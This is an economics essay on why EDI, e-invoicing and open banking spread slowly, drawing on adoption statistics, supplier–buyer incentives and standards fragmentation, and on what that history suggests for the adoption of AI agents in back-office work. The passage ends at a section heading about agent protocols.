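# What the slow spread of EDI, e-invoicing and open banking says about how fast AI agents will spread

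## The three technologies and how far they have spread

Electronic data interchange (EDI), e-invoicing and open banking all pass business or financial data from one organisation's computer to another's without anyone retyping it. With EDI, two firms' computers exchange business documents such as orders and invoices in an agreed format. With e-invoicing, a supplier issues an invoice as structured data that the buyer's software can process. Open banking lets a customer authorise another company to read their bank account data or start payments from the account. Backers expected clear savings from all three technologies, but each spread more slowly than they hoped.

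The history of these three technologies is relevant to how fast AI agents will spread through office work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software and taking actions, without a person approving each one. Firms want agents to handle orders, check invoices and pay suppliers. Sellers of EDI and e-invoicing promised long ago to automate much of this work. How far the older technologies have spread depends heavily on what one counts.

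### An order, an invoice and a payment

Suppose a car assembly plant is running short of brake hoses and orders 400 more by EDI. The plant's purchasing system creates the order, and translation software turns it into a file with set places for the buyer's name, delivery address, part number, quantity and price. The file travels over the internet or through a value-added network, a private company that routes such files. The supplier's software checks that the sender is a known trading partner and that the file follows the agreed format, then converts the contents for the supplier's own order system and loads them. If there are no problems, the order is in the production schedule within minutes, without anyone at the supplier typing anything. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* gives car assembly as its prime example of electronic ordering,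 because the plants hold few spare parts and need each delivery to arrive just as the line runs out of them.

Once the supplier has shipped the hoses, it needs to be paid. The EU Payment Observatory, a European Commission initiative that tracks how promptly firms pay each other, divides the process into seven steps in *How electronic invoicing helps reduce late payments in commercial transactions* (2024). The supplier prepares, issues and sends the invoice; the buyer receives it, approves it, books it into the accounts and schedules the payment. If the invoice is on paper, a clerk at the plant opens the envelope, keys the figures into the accounting system and finds someone with authority to approve them. An e-invoice puts each figure in a labelled field, so the buyer's software can load the total, the tax and the order number and run a first check before anyone looks at them.

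A PDF attached to an email does not count as an e-invoice, although many people call it one. It is laid out for people to read, and nothing in it reliably marks which number is the total. European law makes the same distinction, which also affects the statistics. In 2023, 29% of Irish firms used invoices suitable for automated processing, 60% used electronic invoices that were not suitable, and 44% used paper, according to *Invoicing*, a release from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (a firm can use more than one kind). Counting all electronic invoices would have put the Irish figure at 60% or more.

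Open banking works through APIs, which are documented interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. When someone connects a budgeting app to their bank account, for example, the app sends them to their bank's website or app, where they log in and approve what to share. The bank then gives the budgeting company a digital key that gives access only to those items. The app uses this key to request the balance and recent transactions, so the company never learns the customer's password.

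To start a payment, the app supplies the amount and the payee, the customer approves them in the bank's app, and the bank moves the money. Amazon's British "Pay by Bank" option works this way. According to The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* (2026), the shopper places an order, then authorises it in the banking app without entering a card number. In a variant called the variable recurring payment, the customer approves a set of limits once and a company then makes payments within them.

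An AI agent with access to the plant's mailbox, purchasing records and accounts can process the brake-hose invoice from the PDF that the supplier emailed. It opens the attachment, reads the total, finds the matching order and compares both with the warehouse log. The invoice bills for 400 hoses, but the log shows that only 380 arrived. A conventional matching program would stop here and queue the invoice for a clerk. The agent can look up the delivery note, write to the supplier to ask for a credit for the missing 20, and hold the invoice until the reply comes. It then books the corrected amount and schedules the payment. The supplier doesn't have to change how it bills or know that an agent was involved.

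Agents can also work with the older technologies. The Payments Association expects agents to use open banking to check balances and start payments within limits the customer sets in advance. It notes that regulators have not yet clarified who is responsible for payments an agent makes on its own.

### Four things that "adopted" can mean

Calling a technology widespread may mean only that it is available, with a standard in place and software on sale to any firm that wants it. It may also mean that most firms use it somewhere, which is what official surveys usually measure, or that a large share of transactions runs through it. Or it may mean that the technology completes transactions unattended, so that an order or an invoice goes from start to end without a person handling it.

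The gaps between these measures can be very wide. A wholesaler that receives 1,000 invoices a month might get 300 of them as structured data from its biggest suppliers. Of those, 180 match the order and the delivery record exactly and go straight to payment. The other 120 have a different price or a missing order number, so a clerk has to sort them out. The wholesaler would tick "yes" for e-invoices on a survey, but its share of transactions is 30% and its rate of unattended completion is 18%. If every firm in the country were like this, national statistics would show 100% adoption while clerks still handled 82 of every 100 invoices.

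EDI had its own version of this, which practitioners called "rip and read". A small supplier whose largest customer insisted on EDI could buy a cheap program that received the order and printed it. Someone then typed the order into the supplier's system. The customer could truthfully list the supplier as an EDI partner, even though the supplier still handled the order as if it had come by fax.

A survey by Spain's national statistics institute, INE, measured part of the gap. It found that 11.22% of firms sent structured e-invoices to other businesses or public bodies, but only 4.39% used them for half or more of their invoices. About three in five of the firms that counted as users therefore sent most of their invoices some other way. 60.17% of the firms still used paper.

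Italy shows that the measures can differ widely even after nearly every firm has joined. The share of Italian firms sending e-invoices rose from 41.6% in 2018 to 94.9% in 2020, after the state made e-invoicing between businesses compulsory. The EU Payment Observatory cites these figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Yet when researchers at the Politecnico di Milano surveyed companies six months into the new regime, only about a third reported registering invoices faster. Companies also often issued two invoices for one sale because the official format had no room for details their customers wanted. The survey came early and recorded impressions, and faster registration is at best a loose proxy for unattended completion. Still, a firm whose invoices now went straight from receipt to payment would presumably have noticed that registration was faster.

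Unattended completion is the measure that matters most for labour, because a firm saves a clerk's time only on transactions the clerk does not touch. It is also the measure with the least evidence. Statistical offices ask firms what they send and receive, and the main Census Bureau and Eurostat series do not record whether a person stepped in afterwards.

### How old they are

EDI is by far the oldest of the three. In the early 1960s a few large American companies had their main suppliers dial in and download orders. Each company used its own format, so a supplier had to write a new program for every customer. EDInternational's *History of EDI*, an undated web page and a weak source for exact years, traces the first shared formats to freight. Transport companies were losing time to paperwork, and in 1968 they formed what became known as the Transportation Data Coordinating Committee, which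 published its first documentation, for railways, in 1975.

Those formats suited freight and little else, so the American National Standards Institute set up a committee, X12, to write standards that any industry could use. This is usually dated to 1979, though EDInternational puts it a year earlier. The grocery and warehousing trades started their own programmes in 1981 and 1982, before the institute published the first five national standards in 1983, fifteen years after the freight companies had first met. American formats fitted foreign trade poorly, and in the late 1980s the United Nations sponsored an international family of standards, EDIFACT, which most countries outside North America came to prefer.

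E-invoicing grew out of EDI, and the two still overlap, since an invoice sent by EDI is an e-invoice. Companies began using EDI for invoices in the 1980s, mainly in the car industry, retail and logistics, according to *The effects of Directive 2014/55/EU on the Internal Market* (European Commission, 2024). From 2005, some EU governments began to require e-invoices from their own suppliers, but each used a national format that did not work with the others. In 2008, eighteen government agencies from eleven countries started Peppol, a project to make such systems compatible. The Commission urged wider use of e-invoicing in 2010 but found in 2012 that public procurement had hardly changed.

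A 2014 EU directive required public bodies to accept e-invoices that met a common European standard, with deadlines in 2019 and 2020, but it let suppliers keep sending paper unless their own government decided otherwise. In 2019, Italy became the first member state to require e-invoices for trade between businesses, and others have since passed or planned similar mandates.

Before there were rules for open banking, budgeting apps and lenders got account data by screen scraping. The customer handed over a password, and software logged in as the customer and copied what was on the page. As Open Banking Expo notes, Britain's regulated version goes back to a 2017 order by the Competition and Markets Authority, which applied to the nine largest banks and building societies. The service went live in January 2018, the same month new European payment rules took effect. Recurring payments from consumers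 to businesses such as energy suppliers arrived only in November 2025.

It is fair to say that EDI and e-invoicing have been spreading for decades. Regulated open banking is less than nine years old, so the evidence from it covers a much shorter period.

### Orders: the American series

The longest consistent record of electronic ordering comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which since 1999 has tracked the share of manufacturers' shipments that customers order electronically. The share was 18.1% in 1999. In 2000 it was 18.4%, or $777 billion, as ACHR News (2002) reported from the Bureau's release. By 2018 it had reached 67.3%, nearly $4.0 trillion out of $6.0 trillion.

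Three decades after the freight companies formed their committee, less than a fifth of American factory output by value was ordered electronically. Manufacturing was still the leading sector. In 2000 the share was 7.7% for wholesalers and 0.9% for retailers, and retail had reached only 9.9% by 2018.

EDI's share of order value is at most 67.3%, and the share completed unattended could be much lower. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats Methodology*, the figure covers any order whose price and terms the parties negotiate over the internet, a private extranet, an EDI network, email or another online system. An order that a buyer emails and a factory clerk retypes counts in full. So does a transfer between two plants of the same company, which doesn't require persuading an outside partner. Because the percentage is a share of value, a carmaker's standing order also counts for far more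 than a small workshop's occasional one.

The electronic share of an industry's shipments can also rise without firms changing how they trade. Between 1999 and 2018, American clothing manufacturers' electronic shipments fell by 69.2% in dollars, but their share of the industry's shipments rose from 26.5% to 51.4% because non-electronic shipments fell even faster. Paper manufacturing is a clearer example of diffusion, the spread of a technology through the firms and tasks that could use it. Its electronic shipments grew from $15.3 billion to $145.1 billion, and their share rose from 9.8% to 75.9%.

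The Bureau also published data for 2022, but they come from a full economic census of about 290,000 establishments, while the 2021 estimates come from a sample of about 50,000 plants. Part of any change between those years may therefore reflect the change in method, so 2018 is the safer end point for a comparison with 2000.

Official counts of EDI alone are harder to find. According to *ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises*, from Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute, 1.9% of Bulgarian firms made EDI-type sales in 2024. Bulgaria is a late adopter of business software, so its figure can't be projected onto the United States. But it suggests that a technology can carry a great deal of trade by value even when nearly all firms don't use it.

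### Invoices: Europe before and after the directive

When the European Commission prepared its e-invoicing directive in 2013, it estimated that e-invoices made up 4–15% of invoicing in the EU. The high end of that range is almost four times the low end, so the Commission was about to legislate on e-invoicing with only a rough idea of how widely it was used.

Eurostat instead measures the share of firms that send any e-invoices. By 2023 that share was 97.5% in Italy. It was also close to universal in Finland, which had no general legal duty to send them, while hardly any firms did so in Poland and Bulgaria. An average across countries this different describes none of them very well. Spain falls in between. In one survey round, INE found that 35.14% of Spanish firms with at least ten employees sent structured invoices. The share was 31.97% among firms with 10 to 49 staff and 65.4% among those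 with 250 or more.

heise online's *One in three companies has never sent an e-invoice* reports a more recent YouGov poll of German companies, taken a few months before a further stage of the national mandate takes effect in 2027. It found that 42% sent e-invoices regularly, another 25% had tried it, and the remaining third never had. Easybill, an invoicing company with an interest in the result, commissioned the poll. A count of companies that have ever used e-invoicing would include the 25% that don't use it regularly.

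The nearest thing to an update of the 4–15% estimate, which measured the share of invoices rather than firms, comes from the consultancy Billentis. Qvalia's *Billentis report 2026*, a summary by a company that sells e-invoicing software, puts the electronic share of invoices between businesses at 29% worldwide, 64% in Europe and 78% in Latin America. The European figure looks high beside Spain's 35% of firms, but both can be right, since large firms adopt first and send a disproportionate number of invoices. However, the Billentis figure is for Europe rather than the EU, Billentis and the Commission counted differently, and a vendor has little reason to circulate a low number. The electronic share has certainly risen since 2013, but the size of the rise is much less certain.

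### Payments and balances: the British count

Britain's open banking figures come from Open Banking Limited, the body that runs the standard, and are the most up to date of the three sets. FF News' *UK reaches 7 million Open Banking users milestone* gives the January 2023 total as 7 million. The count was 16.56 million in November 2025 (Open Banking Limited, 2026) and 18.81 million in June 2026, down 4.2% from May, according to a later release by the same body. The count can fall because it covers only connections used during the month.

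Open Banking Limited's user figures count connections rather than people. Anton Joachim, a data scientist at the organisation, explains that it cannot tell when the same customer appears at more than one bank brand, so someone who links accounts at three brands is counted three times. Yet Open Banking Limited's *2 Billion API calls and 15 Million users* (2025) described 15.1 million connections as "nearly 1 in 3 UK adults", which is accurate only if hardly anyone links accounts at more than one brand. The figures also miss customers who connect accounts elsewhere, because only the brands of the nine banks under the 2017 order report data. Nobody has published enough to show whether the overcount or the undercount is larger.

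The traffic figures show that the two halves of open banking, account information and payments, differ in how much they get done without a person present. Programs made 2.81 billion API calls in June 2026, roughly 150 for each connection, or five a day, which is more often than people check their balance. About 80% of the traffic in mid-2025 was for account information, and much of that must have been software refreshing data with no one watching. Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats* shows that successful calls had passed 3.13 billion a month by October.

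Customers made 40.16 million open banking payments in June, about two per connection. About four in five of these, 32.43 million, were single payments, which require the customer to approve each one. The other 7.73 million were recurring payments under limits the customer had approved beforehand, mostly transfers between the customer's own accounts.

The Payments Association thinks many people expected open banking to have spread further by now. It compares open banking with contactless cards, which reached Britain in 2007 and now account for 76% of debit card transactions and 66% of credit card transactions. It also explains that the comparison favours contactless because the cards replaced cash for small purchases, carried a single recognisable logo, and were promoted by the high-street banks and large retailers. Contactless cards have also had nineteen years to spread, while open banking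 has had just over eight.

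## Who pays and who gains

Firms may refuse to adopt a technology that saves more than it costs across a whole trade, because the savings and the costs fall on different firms. EDI divided large firms from small ones in this way. *Strategic and Operational Benefits of B2B Data Exchange Technologies* cites a 2001 source reporting that 95% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, used EDI, compared with 5% of smaller companies.

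To illustrate how such a gap can arise, using invented but plausible numbers, suppose EDI saves a firm $2 per document but costs $10,000 a year for software, network fees and upkeep. The firm breaks even at 5,000 documents a year. A buyer that exchanges 100,000 documents a year gains $190,000, while a supplier that exchanges 300 loses $9,400.

The supplier's refusal may leave the two firms better off overall. If the buyer also saves only $2 on each of those 300 documents, the supplier would have to spend $10,000 to save the two firms $1,200 between them. Refusal is wasteful only when the buyer gains much more from the supplier's joining than cheaper paperwork. If prompt shipping data also lets the buyer hold fewer spare parts, for example, the supplier's joining might be worth $12,000 a year to the buyer in total. The two firms would then gain $2,600 between them, but the supplier would still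 lose $9,400 and so would still refuse.

### Why each firm waits for the others

EDI also has a network effect, meaning that its value to each user rises as more of their partners use it. Most of the supplier's $10,000 cost is the same however many customers it connects to. If each customer exchanges 300 documents a year with it, EDI starts to save the supplier money once 17 of them use it. This assumes that one set-up serves all 17, which differences in format often prevented. Every firm has a reason to wait until adoption reaches critical mass, the level beyond which the next firm gains from joining without any outside push, so growth sustains itself.

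A large buyer has more reason to hurry, because it has to run paper and electronic processes side by side until its last supplier has switched. *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* (Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter, 1995) lists ending these parallel systems among the main reasons EDI needs wide adoption to pay off fully. Suppose the buyer's paper process costs $60,000 a year for a mailroom and scanning equipment, plus $2 a document. With 100,000 documents on paper, each costs $2.60 to handle. Once 90,000 of them have moved to EDI, the remaining 10,000, which come from the suppliers with the least reason to join, still need the mailroom and cost $8 each.

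In the late 1990s, most firms still did not use EDI. Van Heck and Ribbers (1999), in *The Adoption and Impact of EDI in Dutch SME's*, report that about 25,000 of a potential 400,000 Dutch companies used it. They cite an estimate of 100,000 out of 1.9 million for the United States.

### Chrysler's savings and its suppliers

The best evidence of how much a large buyer could gain from EDI comes from Chrysler, the American carmaker. *Business Value of Information Technology* (Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur, 1995) analysed a decade of performance data from the company's assembly centres. It controlled for production volume, the mix of vehicles, the complexity of the parts, the model, and engineering changes. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because a plant that builds more varied or more complicated cars needs more parts and makes more mistakes whether or not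 it has EDI.

By one estimate, better information exchange with suppliers saved a carmaker about $60 a vehicle. Cheaper preparation and sending of documents brought the estimated total to over $100 a vehicle, or $220 million a year across the company. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing sooner and more accurately which parts were on the way, which a buyer's own clerks can't achieve by themselves.

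The $220 million was Chrysler's gain. Data from its assembly centres can't show what the suppliers gained or lost, and the suppliers had little choice about taking part. By 1989 Chrysler required the suppliers of its assembly plants to use the American X12 messages, according to *Implementing EDI under Suspicions of Coercion*, a University of Houston teaching case. Another part of the case, *Chrysler in the 1990's*, reports some 17 million transactions a year and 1,600 outside suppliers. That averages over 10,000 transactions per supplier, twice the break-even point in the invented example, so many suppliers may well have covered their costs. But many small suppliers could have handled far fewer transactions than the average. The case also lists benefits for suppliers, including inventory cuts of "up to 75%", but the typical cut is unknown.

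Parts stocks are indirect evidence of how the gains were divided. Lieberman and Asaba (1997), in *Inventory Reduction and Productivity Growth*, found that between the late 1960s and the early 1990s, American carmakers' stocks of parts and materials fell from 2.7% of vehicle sales to 1.4%, while their suppliers' stocks of finished parts rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. In Japan, suppliers cut theirs by 40%. Lieberman and Asaba suspect that American suppliers were slow to adopt just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only as the line needs them, and also that carmakers shifted some of their stockholding back onto suppliers. That shift can't explain much of the carmakers' reduction, since their stocks fell by thirteen times as much as the suppliers' rose. The figures also reflect just-in-time as a whole, and EDI was not yet common for much of the period. Reekers and Smithson (1996), in *The role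 of EDI in inter-organizational coordination in the European automotive industry*, studied EDI at German and British carmakers and found that carmakers and suppliers had both streamlined their work, but that the carmakers still improved their production at their suppliers' expense.

A trading partner who is pushed into EDI can still gain a lot, though. *Can EDI Benefit Adopters?* (Lee, Clark and Tam, 1999) followed 31 grocery chains that set up EDI with Campbell, the soup maker. Daily stock records showed that the chains sold through their inventory faster and ran out of products less often. The chains had changed how they restocked as well as how they sent documents, under a scheme called continuous replenishment. Grocery chains are not typical small suppliers, however. *An Empirical Analysis of Benefits of Electronic Data Interchange (EDI) Implementation* (Khazanchi, 2002) surveyed 86 mostly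 small and medium-sized firms in Kentucky and found that the average reported gains were small. On a scale where 3 meant no change and lower was better, transaction costs scored 2.69 and inventory 2.76.

### What made small firms adopt

In the summer of 1993, Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter interviewed managers at seven suppliers to the government of British Columbia, which was planning to move its purchasing to EDI. Each supplier had fewer than 200 employees. The researchers had looked for small firms that could already use EDI, but only two of the seven could.

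The study explained the firms' decisions by three factors: the benefits managers expected, whether the firm had the money and computer skills to adopt EDI, and pressure from competitors and, above all, trading partners. Among the five firms without EDI, dependence on the government matched willingness to adopt in every case. A food wholesaler that made 20% of its sales to the government was willing, although its manager saw little advantage in EDI. The owner of a one-person engineering business with about $15,000 in working capital and no fax machine was also willing, because the government was her largest client. A video and print company had the computers but made less than 8% of its sales to the government, and its manager called EDI "a pain in the neck to implement".

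Pressure alone would have produced little automation. Iacovou and colleagues found that all the firms without EDI planned to "rip and read", printing the messages and processing them by hand. The most integrated user was an office furniture retailer whose main supplier had paid for the installation, maintenance and staff training. The study covered only seven firms, five of which described only what they intended to do, so it is more useful for suggesting reasons than for ranking them.

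Surveys have since tested the three factors on more firms. Chwelos, Benbasat and Dexter surveyed senior purchasing managers for *Empirical Test of an EDI Adoption Model* (2001) and found that all three predicted whether a firm intended to adopt EDI, with pressure and readiness mattering considerably more than expected benefits. Their preliminary results, reported in *The Adoption and Impact of Electronic Data Interchange* (1997) from a Canadian survey with 320 usable replies, had put readiness behind the other two, so the importance of pressure is a more consistent finding than that of readiness.

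The Dutch study covered 137 firms with fewer than 100 employees, 54 of which used EDI. Among these 54, outside pressure accounted for 41% of the variation in how far firms had adopted and integrated EDI, and expected benefits for less than 8%. Among the 83 firms that didn't use EDI, expected benefits accounted for 50% of the variation in intentions to adopt it, and pressure for less than 9%. It seems that expected benefits matter more while firms are deciding whether to adopt EDI, but pressure from customers matters more to how fully they eventually adopt it.

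Van Heck and Ribbers conclude that most small businesses adopt EDI because a main customer or supplier forces them to. Their own classification of the firms doesn't fit this well, since only 8 of the 54 users fall into the groups under high pressure and most users reported real benefits. Pressure may explain why some firms used EDI more than others, but not why most of them started. The study also found no link between how thoroughly a firm had integrated EDI and how much it gained. Van Heck and Ribbers suggest that the gains may have gone to the larger partner, but they did not measure this.

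### When to subsidise and when to threaten

A buyer that wants a reluctant supplier to join can offer money or threaten to take its business elsewhere. In the invented example, joining costs the supplier $9,400 a year and is worth $12,000 to the buyer, so any yearly payment between those amounts leaves both better off. A threat costs the buyer nothing if it works, but it works only if the supplier earns more from the buyer than it would spend on joining. A supplier that makes $40,000 a year from the buyer will give in, while one that makes $5,000 will walk away, and the buyer will lose both the supplier and the $12,000.

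*Electronic Data Interchange* (Wang and Seidmann, 1995) models EDI adoption among competing suppliers. In the model, a supplier that adopts EDI helps the buyer and harms rival suppliers, because the buyer pays adopters a premium and gives them more of its orders. The buyer may do better to subsidise adoption than to compel it when it has a lot to gain and suppliers' adoption costs are high. If those costs are high enough, its best policy may be to connect only some of its suppliers. Whether the buyer subsidises or compels adoption, it and the final consumers may be the only ones who gain. In the model, EDI also widens cost differences between suppliers and makes the market more concentrated, which could explain why many companies cut the number of their suppliers after introducing it.

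Rivalry between suppliers can also stop a network from growing partway. The first 5 of a buyer's 50 suppliers to adopt EDI can win orders from the rest, but the 46th wins very little. *The Growth of Interorganizational Systems in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Riggins, Kriebel and Mukhopadhyay, 1994) models this in two stages. Some suppliers join early for the extra business, then growth stalls, and the buyer may have to subsidise some of the others to restart it. But suppliers who expect a subsidy may wait for it, which slows the first stage and lowers the buyer's profit. The buyer is therefore better off if suppliers don't expect a subsidy, even if it expects to pay one.

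Threats also have limits. Barua and Lee (1997), in *An Economic Analysis of the Introduction of an Electronic Data Interchange System*, model a manufacturer that has two competing suppliers and cuts its orders from a supplier that doesn't adopt EDI. A small supplier may have to join just to keep up with its rival, and end up worse off than if the system had never existed. Under some conditions, a harsher penalty makes both the manufacturer and the supplier that joins second worse off.

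These models have few firms and simple assumptions, but one study of actual use also favours help over force. Son, Narasimhan and Riggins (2005), in *Effects of Relational Factors and Channel Climate on EDI Usage*, surveyed 233 suppliers already connected to a large American home improvement retailer. Support from the retailer increased both the volume and the variety of documents that suppliers exchanged by EDI, while the retailer's use of its power did not. All 233 had already joined, so this is consistent with the evidence that pressure gets firms to join. A buyer can threaten a supplier into accepting electronic orders, but it has much less control over whether the supplier uses them well.

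Threats also work less well further down the supply chain. Kurokawa and Manabe (2002), in *Determinants of EDI (Electronic Data Interchange) Adoption and Integration*, cite earlier research on American carmakers' direct suppliers. These suppliers used EDI because the carmakers insisted on it, but they couldn't make their own suppliers do the same. The second-tier firms thought EDI had high costs and low benefits, and that it favoured the buyer.

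### When the reluctant side is a bank

Open banking has the same split, but here the large firms are the reluctant ones. A bank has to build an API, keep it secure and answer millions of requests, and much of the benefit goes to other companies. A lender can read a customer's account history and offer a cheaper loan than the bank would have. When a shop takes payment straight from the account instead of by card, the customer's bank loses the fee it would have earned on the card payment. Banks benefit too, since they can use the same system to show customers their accounts held elsewhere, but a bank with many customers has more to lose from open data than a newcomer does.

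The remedies used for EDI don't work as well for open banking. Chrysler could drop a supplier that refused to use EDI, but a budgeting start-up can't threaten a high-street bank and rarely has the money to subsidise one. It could pay the bank for each data request, if the law lets banks charge. In Britain, commercial pressure could not make banks share account data, but the competition authority's 2017 order did.

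### Tasks that one firm can automate alone

For AI agents, a lot depends on whether a task needs another organisation's cooperation. A task is one-sided if a firm can automate it without another organisation changing anything or agreeing to it, and two-sided if it can't. Ten common back-office tasks divide roughly as follows.

| Task for the agent | Kind | What another organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
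| Enter orders that customers send by email | One-sided | Nothing |
| Match invoices with orders and delivery records | One-sided | Nothing |
| Check staff expense claims | One-sided | Nothing |
| Reconcile bank statements with the accounts | One-sided | Nothing, if the firm downloads its own statements |
| Prepare monthly management reports | One-sided | Nothing |
| Remind customers about overdue invoices | One-sided | Nothing |
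| Pay suppliers without a person approving each payment | Two-sided | The bank must accept the agent's instructions |
| Check a supplier's live stock before ordering | Two-sided | The supplier must give access to its stock system |
| Settle a disputed invoice with no person at either firm | Two-sided | The other firm must let its software agree to a credit |
| Restock a customer's warehouse automatically | Two-sided | The customer must share its stock data |

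A firm can sometimes automate part of a job on its own but need another firm to act before the rest can be automated. In the brake-hose example, the buyer's agent detected that 20 hoses were missing and emailed the supplier to request a credit. The buyer needed nobody's permission to automate those steps, and a clerk at the supplier could answer the email as usual. Only the supplier could decide to remove the clerk as well.

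One-sided tasks avoid most of the problems EDI had. The firm that pays for the agent also gets the savings, and an agent that reads emailed orders is just as useful if no other firm has one, so a firm has no reason to wait for a critical mass of users or a subsidy. Volume still matters, but the break-even point can be much lower. If an agent costs a small supplier $400 a year and saves the same $2 a document, the supplier with 300 documents comes out $200 ahead, before counting the time someone spends checking the agent's work.

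Agents may also save less than EDI did. About three-fifths of Chrysler's gain per vehicle from EDI came from better information from its suppliers, and about two-fifths from cheaper document handling. An agent that reads a supplier's emailed shipping notice can save the typing, but if the supplier sends the notice a day late, the plant still needs an extra day's worth of parts in stock.

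## Standards: agreeing on format and on meaning

An agent can read a supplier's emailed invoice without any agreement with the supplier about format, but firms that use EDI have to agree on how messages travel between them, how the contents are laid out, and what each field means. A published standard can cover some of this and leave the rest to the firms. The first American freight standard, for example, covered what messages contained but not how they were sent, according to Information Builders' *A Brief History of Electronic Data Interchange*.

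### An EDI invoice, field by field

Suppose the brake-hose supplier bills the car plant for 400 hoses at $6.25 each, using X12, the American family of EDI standards. The core of the invoice would look like this:

```
BIG*20261102*7731*20261026*5518~
IT1*1*400*EA*6.25**BP*BH220~
TDS*250000~
```

A full invoice would also have an electronic envelope naming the sender and receiver. Asterisks separate the fields, and a tilde ends each line.

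| Text | What it means |
|---|---|
| BIG | The invoice starts here |
| 20261102 | Invoice date: 2 November 2026 |
| 7731 | Invoice number |
| 20261026 | Date of the plant's order |
| 5518 | The plant's order number |
| IT1 | A line for one item starts here |
| 1 | Line number |
| 400 | Quantity billed |
| EA | Unit of measure: each |
| 6.25 | Price per unit |
| (empty) | Optional code for the basis of the price |
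| BP | The next field is the buyer's part number |
| BH220 | The part number |
| TDS | The total follows |
| 250000 | Total in cents, so $2,500.00 |

The plant's software identifies most fields only by position. If the supplier left out one of the two asterisks after the price, the part number would move one place to the left and the software would not find it.

These three lines would be the same whether the supplier sent them over the internet or through a private network. They also leave some of their meaning for the supplier and the plant to agree on, such as whether $6.25 includes a volume discount. If the supplier packs hoses in boxes of ten and its staff count a box as "each", the invoice is valid X12 but bills for 4,000 hoses.

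### Why published standards did not end custom work

Companies that traded internationally faced two families of standards, X12 and the United Nations' EDIFACT. Pupik's 1997 overview, *Explanation*, describes X12 as having more messages than EDIFACT, but smaller and less comprehensive ones. X12 was well ahead in practice, with 37,000 American users in 1992, while EDIFACT had only 43 finished messages in 1994. The X12 committee agreed to merge its standards into EDIFACT, but American users tended to see EDIFACT as foreign. Europeans were reluctant too, because EDIFACT was already a compromise between X12 and their own standards. The two families never merged, and Information Builders notes that some companies use both.

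A firm that chose X12 still had a lot to decide. The committee's first 5 standards had grown to 100 by 1990, and the family later grew to more than 275 document types. Pupik explains that X12 won acceptance by absorbing each industry's requirements. The grocery trade, for instance, brought its own definitions when it joined in 1989. Other industries had to accept the additions, and drug manufacturers ended up with a more sophisticated standard than they needed. An invoice format that suits every industry needs a field for anything that any industry might put on an invoice, so most of the fields have to be optional.

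Large buyers responded by issuing implementation guides, a company's or industry's own rules for filling in a standard document. Suppose one of the hose supplier's customers wants its own part numbers, an invoice for each delivery and freight on a separate line. Another wants the supplier's part numbers, one invoice a week and freight included in the unit price. Both use the X12 invoice correctly. The supplier has to match the fields in its own system to each customer's version, which is called mapping. For the second customer it also has to switch to weekly billing, which mapping alone can't do.

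If 100 firms all traded with one another and each pair used its own format, they would need 4,950 formats (100 × 99 ÷ 2). With one truly common format, they would need only 100 connections, one for each firm. But a supplier whose 40 customers each have their own implementation guide still needs 40 mappings, or 120 if it exchanges orders, shipping notices and invoices with every customer.

Guides put most of this work on suppliers. Suppose the 100 firms are 20 buyers and 80 suppliers, and every supplier sells to every buyer. With a common format, each firm needs one mapping for invoices, or 100 in total. If each buyer issues its own guide, each buyer still needs only one mapping but each supplier needs 20, for a total of 1,620. Buyers had little reason to give up their guides, because they would have had to change their own systems while the savings went to their suppliers.

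Firms also have to maintain their mappings. Older versions of X12 used six-digit dates and newer ones use eight-digit dates, so a supplier whose customers upgraded at different times had to support both. Pupik lists incompatible software and standards among the reasons EDI grew more slowly than it might have.

### National versions of the European e-invoice

Europe tried to avoid this by agreeing on meaning first. In 2017, the European Committee for Standardization published the e-invoicing standard EN 16931, which lists the items an invoice can contain and defines each one. *Electronic Invoicing*, a guide from Italy's digital agency, AgID, names Universal Business Language (UBL) and Cross Industry Invoice (CII) as the two layouts the standard allows. A program that can read both should be able to read any invoice that follows the standard.

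The standard came with only non-binding advice on how to send invoices. In its 2024 report on the e-invoicing directive, the European Commission called transmission one of the main challenges. Large companies often required small suppliers to use particular e-invoicing networks, which didn't connect to one another. A supplier could therefore use the right format and still need to subscribe to several networks.

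Peppol, which began as a public procurement project, deals with much of this problem. A supplier sends its invoice to one service provider, called an access point. The access point looks up the buyer's provider and forwards the invoice to it, much as an email provider does. By the time of the Commission's report, 23 EU member states had Peppol-based systems.

Countries can also narrow EN 16931 with a national "core invoice usage specification" or add to it with an "extension". Both work much like a large buyer's implementation guide, except that the buyer is a government. The Commission found that national platforms had implemented the standard differently, which caused compatibility problems. In its survey of small and medium-sized firms, 41% reported technical difficulties with e-invoicing, including having to support several formats.

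Sources disagree about whether Italy's national format, FatturaPA, complies with the European standard, EN 16931. The European Commission's country page on Italy, updated in August 2025, describes it as "aligned with" the standard. Infinite IT's *Italy moves to align its e-invoicing system with EU ViDA*, a blog post from an e-invoicing vendor, says it is "not natively compliant".

The vendor is right, judging by *Technical rules relating to the management of invoices* (2024), from Italy's revenue agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate. When a foreign supplier sends a public body an invoice in UBL or CII, the national platform checks it against EN 16931 and then against Italy's own restrictions. It rejects invoices that fail, translates the rest into FatturaPA and delivers both versions. Where necessary, it attaches a list of values that had no equivalent in FatturaPA and another of values it shortened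 to fit. The Commission's page also describes the conversion and adds that most Italian authorities are set up to process the FatturaPA version. Italian public bodies therefore accept invoices that follow the European standard, as the directive requires, but FatturaPA is a separate format.

Even this official translation needs regular upkeep. Agenzia delle Entrate issued five versions of the rules between April 2021 and May 2024, and every one changed the mapping. More changes are coming, because the European standard has a new version. According to the European Commission's *CEN releases new version of the European eInvoicing standard* (2026), standards bodies from 17 member states voted for it and the rest abstained. eConnect's *EN 16931, CIUS and PINT*, a vendor's guide, says the new version is not backward-compatible, so software written for the 2017 version may not read the new invoices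 correctly.

Britain's nine largest banks had to follow one API standard for open banking, so a budgeting company could use largely the same requests for all of them. EU law required banks to give access but did not prescribe an API. The Berlin Group, an association of banks and payment companies, wrote one specification, while French and Polish banks developed others. A company that wants customers across the EU has to support several specifications or pay an intermediary that does.

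### What the agent protocols specify

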